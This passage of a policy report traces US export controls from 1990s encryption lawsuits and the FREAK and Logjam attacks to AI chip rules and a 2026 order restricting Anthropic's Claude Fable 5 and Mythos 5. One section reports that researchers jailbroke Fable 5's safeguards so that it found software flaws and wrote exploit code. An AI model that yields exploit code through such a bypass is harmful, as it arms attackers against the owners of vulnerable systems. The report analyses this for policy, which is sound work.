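While the administration was rewriting the rules, three programmers challenged them in court. The government argued that encryption software is a machine in written form, and that the rules controlled what the software did, not the ideas in it. The challengers answered that programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers to run, and that requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint on speech.

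Officials had difficulty separating printed source code from software. When Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about a cryptography textbook containing source code, the department let the book go abroad but classified a floppy disk with the same code as a munition. A federal judge in Washington ruled against Karn in March 1996, holding that the control was aimed at the software's function and that courts could not review the decision to list it. The 1996 rule that transferred encryption controls to the Commerce Department kept the distinction between print and disks, though the Bureau of Export Administration reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could read. MIT Press had already shown how little the distinction achieved by publishing the source code of PGP, Philip Zimmermann's email encryption program, in a typeface designed for scanning. A grand jury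 investigated Zimmermann for over a year without bringing charges.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, had more success in court. A federal judge in California ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech, and later that the licensing system was unconstitutional. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed in May 1999. On 30 September, two weeks after Gore's announcement, the court decided to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then argued that the new rules had made the case moot, and the rehearing never took place.

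Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. He challenged the export controls and lost in 1998, but in April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code and that courts must also weigh the code's function against national security interests. It sent the case back because the rules had changed, and no appeals court precedent settles whether the export controls of the 1990s were constitutional.

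### Which pressures came first

Several pressures preceded the relaxation, and people who explain it by only one can usually find a date that fits.

| Pressure | What the administration did next |
|---|---|
| 1996: key-length study, first bills in Congress, a National Research Council report against the policy, Bernstein's first win | October 1996: 56-bit exports in return for key recovery |
| July 1998: the machine breaks DES | September 1998: 56-bit exports without key recovery |
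| 1999: Bernstein wins on appeal, the Echelon report appears, a House bill clears five committees | September 1999: any key length for most customers |
| June 2000: the European Union frees encryption exports | July 2000: the same for American exporters |

Pressure from Congress best explains the 1999 decision to relax the controls. The House was heading towards a vote on the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) bill when the administration announced similar changes. By acting first, the administration kept the power to change the rules again. This explanation is weakened by the fact that earlier versions of the bill never came close to the votes needed to override a promised veto. But a veto would have hurt Gore politically, because he was running for President and needed support in Silicon Valley. Deutch's memoranda also show that officials had worried about such bills since 1996.

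The dates don't show how much industry lobbying mattered, because it preceded every step. Companies seem to have influenced the policy mostly through Congress and the coming election. Their best argument was internet commerce, and the 1998 rule reflects this by relaxing controls on strong encryption first for banks, insurers and online shops.

Foreign competition did less to loosen the controls than the usual account suggests. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, wrote that the government first denied that foreign products existed, then called them poor after studies found hundreds. Clinton's 1996 order allowed officials to ignore such products, and the controls lasted three more years. The administration reacted much faster when European governments changed their own law. Its January 2000 rule had promised to protect American exporters if the European Union freed its encryption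 trade, and it acted within weeks of the European decision.

The DES-cracking machine was demonstrated two months before the 1998 announcement, but officials had to make a decision anyway because the key recovery offer was due to expire that December. The demonstration may even have made it easier to allow 56-bit exports, since a cipher that a private group could break was less of a problem for the NSA. But the demonstration does not explain why officials allowed exports with keys of any length a year later.

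The courts probably influenced the treatment of source code more than the rest of the relaxation. Bernstein won his appeal four months before the 1999 announcement, and the special terms for free source code addressed much of his complaint. Junger won too late to affect those terms. Karn had lost, and three years of lower-court rulings for Bernstein had not made the government give up the controls.

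Support for the controls within the government also weakened. Officials had justified them publicly by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, so their proposals gradually served the police more than the intelligence agencies. The police need access to particular suspects' messages, while the intelligence agencies scan traffic in bulk. The intelligence agencies then argued less forcefully for the controls. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial products, but companies would not build strong encryption into products they could not export.

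Free software also made the controls harder to enforce. A licensing system needs an identifiable manufacturer, but volunteers in many countries were writing the code together. If an American operating system shipped without encryption, foreign programmers could add it. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, Sherman (2026) cites the generally poor record of controls on software and data.

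### What the rules still cover

The text of the regulations is still broad. Under BIS's *Encryption items*, exporters need a licence for controlled encryption products to every country except Canada unless an exception applies. Mass-market products leave these controls once the maker or BIS has classified them. People who publish source code have to notify BIS only if it uses "non-standard cryptography", roughly, methods that no recognised standards body has approved or published. Most other products qualify for an exception set out in BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*. The main limits on that exception are these:

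- It does not cover embargoed countries, and exporters may not use it to release source code or technology to their nationals.
- Companies need a licence to sell high-capacity network equipment to the more sensitive foreign government bodies outside a list of favoured countries. The threshold for a virtual private network, for example, is 250 megabits a second with keys longer than 80 bits.
- Government buyers outside those countries also need a licence for unpublished source code, products customised for governments, quantum cryptography, network penetration tools and emergency-service radios.
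- Codebreaking tools need a licence for government buyers everywhere.
- Technology for non-standard cryptography, and products whose encryption customers can replace with their own, qualify only for buyers based in the favoured countries.

Makers of encryption chips, software libraries and some forensic tools must submit them for classification and wait 30 days before selling them to many customers. An official at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters, reviews these requests. Encryption designed for military use remains on the Munitions List.

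In December 1996, Commerce first applied the EAR to encryption that had been on the Munitions List. Ten years later, the controls covered fewer products and customers and had not expanded in any other way, so the case counts as a net contraction under the coding rule. Officials kept the controls that matter most for spying on foreign governments and telephone networks, so it was not a full repeal.

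### Export-grade ciphers in 2015

The limits caused damage long after the government dropped them. Under the 1990s rules, exported software typically used 512-bit keys for the public-key step that sets up a secure connection. Public-key ciphers need much longer keys than ordinary ones, and 512 bits was weak even then. Programmers built these "export-grade" modes into web software, and many servers still accepted them in 2015.

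That March, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. A browser and a server agree on a cipher when they connect, and an attacker between them could change the browser's request to one for export-grade encryption. A server that still supported it would reply with a 512-bit key, which several browsers accepted because of a flaw, even though they hadn't requested it. The attacker could then break the key in several hours on rented computers, for about $100, and read or change the traffic. At the time of the disclosure, more than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable.

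Logjam, disclosed in May, used a similar downgrade against a different way of setting up keys and exploited a weakness in the protocol itself. Many servers shared the same 512-bit number, so after about a week of one-time computing, attackers could break each connection in roughly a minute. American users were also exposed, fifteen years after the government had relaxed export controls on strong encryption.

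Despite these costs, the controls may have achieved their original purpose. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, judge that it kept encryption from spreading widely for about forty years.

### Intrusion software

The government later tried to control a different kind of security software, but backed down before its rule took effect. In December 2013 the Wassenaar states responded to sales of spyware to repressive governments by agreeing to control tools for creating, delivering or operating "intrusion software", along with the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. Intrusion software avoids detection or defeats a device's protections in order to take data or run an outsider's instructions.

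BIS proposed an American version in May 2015. It would have required licences for every destination except Canada and offered almost no exceptions. Security researchers and technology companies protested that defenders use the same knowledge as attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product has to explain how to exploit it, and that explanation could count as controlled technology. Under the deemed export rule, discussing the flaw with a foreign colleague in the same American office might also need a licence. BIS received more than 260 comments, and in July it said it would rewrite the proposal.

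American negotiators then asked the other Wassenaar states to change the text. In December 2017 the group exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber attack response. BIS published a narrower rule in October 2021, which took effect the following March. It allowed most sales without a licence but still required one for many sales to government users in countries that raise security concerns.

Security researchers persuaded BIS to abandon its draft within about two months, while the software industry had needed most of a decade to free strong encryption from export controls. BIS had not yet enforced the draft in 2015, and the objectors could point to ordinary defensive work that it would have obstructed. The American rule dates from October 2021, so under the ten-year rule the case stays open until 2031 unless BIS extends the American rule first.

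## Export controls on AI chips, from private letters to general rules

BIS began controlling AI chips in August 2022 by writing privately to two American companies, with no public comment period. It had held one for its 2015 draft on intrusion software and then gave up the draft. Six weeks after the letters, it put the chip restrictions into a general rule, which it has since rewritten several times, usually to make it broader.

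### How an "is informed" letter works

The letters go back to the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, an early 1990s programme to keep American goods out of foreign weapons projects. Lists of controlled items could not do this alone, because weapons programmes also buy ordinary pumps and computers. The Bureau of Export Administration therefore ran a process for telling exporters about buyers that worried officials. In guidance published in 2009, BIS linked being "informed" to weapons of mass destruction and missiles. Another part of the regulations lets BIS write to a company about military users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

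In 2018 Congress gave the letters a basis in ECRA. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* and the sections that follow it require Commerce to maintain ways of telling people "individually by specific notice" that they need a licence to export.

BIS can impose a requirement by letter, effective immediately and without public comment, and can lift it with another letter. It also sends milder private notices, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) describes. In a "red flag" letter, for example, BIS warns a company about a customer but leaves the company to look into the risk.

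The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' licence applications. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that letters do not need those departments' formal approval, according to S&P Global (2026). His claim is open to some dispute because, under the section of the statute that authorises the letters, the Secretary of Commerce must act in consultation with the same departments.

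BIS rarely sent is-informed letters before 2022, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022). It has since used them fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), a lawyer, Fischer, complained that a company may have to stop selling a product while a competitor that got no letter can continue. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected in 2026 that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of general rules.

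### From letters to a rule in six weeks

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence, "effective immediately", to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia, according to the company's account in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 on both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips, according to Converge Digest's *US blocks shipments of NVIDIA's A100* (2022). Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales (Fortune, 2022). AMD, its main American competitor, reported restrictions too. The public learned of the letters because both companies disclosed them to investors.

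BIS issued the general rule on 7 October, 42 days after its letter to Nvidia. The rule applied a similar two-part test to every exporter. It also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and some work by Americans at Chinese chip plants. The letters had stopped the two companies from shipping large orders while officials finished writing the rule.

Letters like these often precede broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. How often is hard to measure, because a letter that leads to no public restriction usually stays private. In May 2025 BIS sent many companies letters halting exports to China of goods including chip-design software and civil aviation items, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports, With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025). BIS lifted the software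 restrictions about five weeks later, during trade talks with Beijing, and wrote no general rule.

### The changes by date

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2022 | Letters to Nvidia and AMD on top AI chips for China and Russia | First use |
| Oct 2022 | General rule, with chipmaking equipment added | Wider |
| Oct 2023 | New chip thresholds, more countries, and a test based on where a buyer has its headquarters | Wider |
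| Dec 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made chipmaking equipment | Wider |
| Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide chip licensing and a control on model weights | Wider on paper |
| Apr 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Wider |
| May 2025 | BIS drops enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule but sends letters on design software | Mixed |
| Jul–Aug 2025 | Design software freed, and H20 sales allowed for a share of revenue | Narrower |
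| Jan 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 | Narrower |
| Nov 2026 | Licences for remote computing and for five more countries | Wider |

The 2022 letters were a narrow first use, since they rested on one ground, military use, and covered one class of chips. Within about four years, the controls covered more kinds of items and targets and reached more territory. Their legal grounds had arguably widened too, because officials cited human rights abuses when they announced the October 2022 rule. The letters set no end date, so duration cannot count as an expansion. Later relaxations mattered to Nvidia, but none returned the controls to their August 2022 scope.

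### How a threshold leads to a wider rule

A chip control needs a threshold, because officials want to block the most powerful chips without blocking every games console. Once BIS publishes the threshold, designers can legally make a chip that falls just below it, and buyers can route restricted chips through places the rule does not cover. Officials then have to accept these workarounds or widen the rule.

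The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

The October 2022 rule applied to chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Link speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. It did the same to the H100 to make the H800. Both new chips calculated as fast as the originals, and neither needed a licence.

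In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also began to measure performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without that measure, a designer could have replaced one large chip with several small ones that each fell below the TPP limit. The new controls covered data-centre chips in any of these groups:

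- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a density of 2.9 and a TPP of 2,368, just over 1 per cent below the 2,400 limit.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | Controlled under 2022 rule | Controlled under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
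| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 calculated far more slowly than the H100 but read data from its memory faster, which helps when a company runs a trained model for many users. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for China, and five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The requirement also covered chips that matched the H20's memory or link speed. In both 2023 and 2025, officials responded to a new chip by changing what they measured.

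BIS also extended the rules to cover rerouted goods. Under the 2022 rule, a Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary in a country where no licence was required. In 2023 BIS required a licence for sales to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operated. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* counted 22 embargoed countries, including China.

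Some of the pressure for wider rules came from American AI developers. The AI Diffusion Rule let buyers in many countries order small numbers of chips without a licence, and these orders did not count towards national limits. Anthropic argued that smugglers could exploit this and asked for a lower threshold for licence-free orders, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls are meant to slow, so it also had a commercial interest in tighter rules.

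### The AI Diffusion Rule and model weights

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. Exporters would have needed a licence or an exception to send advanced chips almost anywhere. The rule gave close allies broad exceptions, limited the quantity most other countries could receive, and made refusal near-certain for embargoed countries. The government also wanted buyers to accept security conditions in return for access, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes.

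The rule also included the first US export control on the weights of advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and the model's design can run the model. The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a scale that few if any developers had reached. Published weights were exempt, partly because a licence requirement cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

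Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it "would have stifled American innovation". Technology companies and allied governments had also protested against it. BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026, when it also deleted the category for model weights. The weights control therefore counts as widening only on paper. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that there was no working list category for Anthropic's models when Commerce restricted them by letter in June 2026.

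Dropping the Diffusion Rule did not undo the earlier controls. The rule had moved part of the 2023 headquarters test into a different section of the regulations, so exporters later asked whether BIS still enforced that part. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued a year after it had stopped enforcing the rest of the rule, BIS replied that it did.

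### Permission in return for payment

In August 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell reduced-performance chips, including the H20, to China if they gave the government 15 per cent of the revenue. ECRA forbids the government to charge any fee in connection with processing or considering a licence application, and the Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports. The administration could answer that the companies had offered the money voluntarily. As with the golden share in US Steel, the companies best placed to sue had accepted the terms to get approval.

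In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for 25 per cent. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20. BIS published the change as a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. BIS left the 2023 thresholds in place, so these chips still needed a licence, but officials were more likely to grant one.

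Under the text in the Federal Register, Nvidia could ship to China no more than half as many of a given chip as it had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test every shipment before export. Applicants also had to list any remote users in China, Russia and six other countries, so officials were already concerned about rented computing ten months before they restricted it.

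### The November 2026 rule

Chinese AI companies could get around a ban on buying chips by renting them. BIS said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a company in Beijing that was barred from buying them.

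Members of Congress tried to close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that Commerce can control under ECRA. The House passed a version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, the second by 369 votes to 22. BIS instead regulated the shipment of the chips, through an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and left the agency's view of remote access largely unchanged.

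Under the new rule, exporting advanced AI chips to any country requires a licence if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, or about 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have nearly three times the threshold's computing power.

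Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains several features that make the control hard to avoid:

- Data centres that share resources over a network count as one, so an operator cannot simply spread a customer's work across several buildings.
- The requirement follows the chips. It applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers later, even if that operator was not party to the original sale.
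- Covered American chips remain under control when a manufacturer builds them into a foreign-made server, however small their share of its value.

A Chinese developer could still rent from several unconnected operators and stay under the limit at each. This would work better for running models than for training them, because training needs fast links between the chips.

Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about the legality of past rentals contestable. BIS exempted recommendation systems for online shops and social media companies.

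The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see an unusually high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, provided that exporters file monthly reports. BIS said it could use import restrictions, new licence requirements or additions to the Entity List to punish countries that tolerate evasion, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). BIS also made it harder for chip factories to show that designs from certain customers fall outside the controls.

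Commerce used its power under ECRA to skip prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), though it is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is unusual and suggests that the White House was no longer willing to leave the matter to BIS.

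The rule followed a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier after reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore-linked company that BIS put on the Entity List a week later. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made deals worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have reached China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, because officials could hardly have written 132 pages in a few days, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that Commerce was already finishing the rule and that it could help answer criticism of the department.

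### Objections to the chip controls

American companies lose sales, which leaves them less money for research. Nvidia's expected loss rose from $400 million in 2022 to $5.5 billion in 2025. Supporters of the controls accept these losses in order to slow Chinese military and AI development. Lifting a control does not always bring the sales back. After Trump allowed exports of the H20 chip, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it.

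Critics also argue that the controls help Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers who would have preferred Nvidia. Cremean (2025) concludes in *AI Export Controls* that controls on AI hardware might bring small short-term benefits but may be counterproductive overall. The best reply is that the United States also restricts the equipment and memory that Chinese chipmakers need, so they cannot easily meet the extra demand. This holds only if the foreign companies that make much of the equipment cooperate.

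Both critics and supporters of the controls cite DeepSeek. The company trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to fall outside the 2022 rule. Critics see a strong Chinese model as proof that the controls failed, but V3's success is better evidence against that rule's threshold than against controls in general. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in April 2025 that the supercomputer DeepSeek used probably broke a separate American rule on large Chinese systems, and that the Chinese company Tencent had probably broken the same rule with H20 chips.

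If that is right, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had trouble enforcing the rules it already had. It has asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. It has also imposed large penalties, including a $252 million fine in 2026 on the equipment maker Applied Materials for shipping machines through South Korea to a listed Chinese company without a licence in 2021 and 2022. The fine was twice the value of the goods. By the time of the fine, BIS had widened the chip rules several times, although Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

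## The 2026 export order against Anthropic's models, and what followed

In 2022 BIS took 42 days to turn its private letters about AI chips into a general rule. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the same kind of letter about two AI models, but it withdrew the requirement after 18 days and wrote no general rule on models. Officials still had more influence over new releases in July than in May, because developers had begun to accept their requests and make commitments to them. The coding rule counts only uses of a legal power, so a fair coding has to distinguish orders, requests that might be followed by an order, and voluntary commitments by companies.

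### The Pentagon label and the June executive order

Anthropic was already fighting the government in court. It had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After contract talks failed, the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026 and began looking for other AI suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called that label legally dubious. Anthropic's challenges in federal courts in Washington and California were both pending in late June, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, ruled out Anthropic's return (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The label is not an export control and is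 not part of the coding, but it gave people a reason to suspect the government's motives in June.

On 2 June President Trump signed an order on the security of frontier models. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

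Trump added a clause specifying that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models. Another clause preserved agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days later Commerce used one of those powers, so it could require Anthropic to get a licence without contradicting the order's wording.

### The letter and the shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters, carried by Dawn, 2026).

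Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, an official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Michael later said the export controls came two hours after the company refused.

The letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before exporting either model or transferring it to a foreign national, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach.

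Commerce restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Americans therefore lost access without Commerce having to claim any power over them. The same letter would have done far less damage to a developer that already verified its customers' citizenship.

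Over the next two weeks Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" named in an annex, according to Semafor's *US releases Anthropic's powerful model Mythos to some US companies*. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could also use the model.

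Fable 5 stayed blocked until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and it returned the next day. Officials had already released the less guarded model to users they had approved, which suggests that they cared at least as much about who was using a model as about its safeguards.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic has confirmed that the jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about how dangerous this was.

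David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, defended the administration's export order. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, which he described as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the administration issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

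Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several less capable models, including one of OpenAI's, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. It also said that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after its June changes.

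Anthropic's account is better documented, since it named the models it compared, while the government published no evaluation. But the company had a great deal to lose from the shutdown, and its answer does not fully address the government's concern. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, so a small flaw in its safeguards could be an early sign of a larger one, even if nothing harmful had got through yet. Anthropic expected that someone would probably find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of abilities eventually.

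Officials also gave more than one reason for the order. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the models locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, which might take a few weeks. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House, but Kessler said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call". As with Huawei's place on the Entity List, the legal ground was probably narrower than the concern behind it.

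### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick attached conditions to the withdrawal. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick said Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

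Anthropic described its side in more detail:

- It would give officials early access to any model that materially advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards.
- It would tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It would set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with officials and competitors towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

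It had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but refused harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic had already let the government test models before release for nearly two years. The arrangement added promises about models that did not yet exist and a penalty for breaking those promises. It looks like a CFIUS mitigation agreement, but without the statutory authority, deadlines and annual reports to Congress that go with one.

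### The provisions that Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on 15 CFR 744.22, a section of the EAR, and 50 USC 4817, a section of ECRA. Section 744.22 lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or end user in certain countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied the requirement to foreign nationals everywhere, whether or not they had any link to military intelligence.

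Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for the risk, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground. The government could reply that online providers do not know who is behind an account, and that a Russian officer can sign up from Toronto. That is a reasonable argument for checking users' identities but a weaker one for blocking everyone, and Lutnick did not make it in the letter.

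The ECRA section covers "emerging and foundational technologies", meaning technologies essential to national security that officials have identified through a special interagency process. Congress created the process in 2018, but Commerce barely used it. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*, the department asked for comments on what the terms should cover, then took no further action for some time. An export control expert told Reuters that the Anthropic letter was the first use of the section.

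The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, lets Commerce impose interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required", so Congress foresaw letters of this kind. But the same sentence applies to "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and identification under that subsection must include a notice and comment period. In an 18 June letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process and, if not, on what basis he had bypassed it. Commerce could argue that an interim control would be pointless if it had to wait for months of comments. That argument has some merit as policy, but it is hard to find support for it in the statute's text.

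### Whether using a model online is an export

Anthropic needed a licence only if serving a customer counts as exporting the models or, under the deemed export rule, as releasing their technology or source code. A Fable 5 customer sends a prompt and receives a reply, but never sees the weights or source code, and the weights stay on the servers.

BIS has long held that this kind of remote access is not an export, and its advisory opinions to that effect are still on its website, according to Mayer Brown. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a release has to reveal the technology, so briefly seeing an item may not count as a release, and merely having potential access to it does not. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although an engineer with enough time can reconstruct source code from it.

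Commerce's best reply is that a person who can use a model can eventually extract what makes it valuable through distillation, in which a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to Claude. The Harvard Law Review essay answers this argument with the object code rule, under which BIS does not treat the mere possibility of reverse engineering as a release. The analogy is fair, though Commerce could answer that distillation is already happening on a large scale.

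Rozenshtein offers a different theory, that the exported technology is the model's output. The EAR define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled items. Instructions for an attack might therefore qualify, and the customer plainly receives them. But this theory would justify a control on dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the whole model, including harmless uses such as help with tax returns. To defend the broader restriction, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which would require winning the factual dispute about the jailbreak.

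Commerce has its strongest case for controlling the weights, which are the technology itself. A control on the weights alone would have stopped some foreign researchers at Anthropic from working on the models without affecting customers. It might also have excluded people the company needed to repair the safeguards.

According to Rozenshtein, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January because members thought existing law did not cover remote access. That is modest evidence against Commerce's position that online use is an export, since Congress sometimes legislates just to settle a doubt. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips is stronger evidence. The agency restricted shipments, although restricting remote access would have been simpler if it was confident that online use is an export.

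### Published software and the IEEPA alternative

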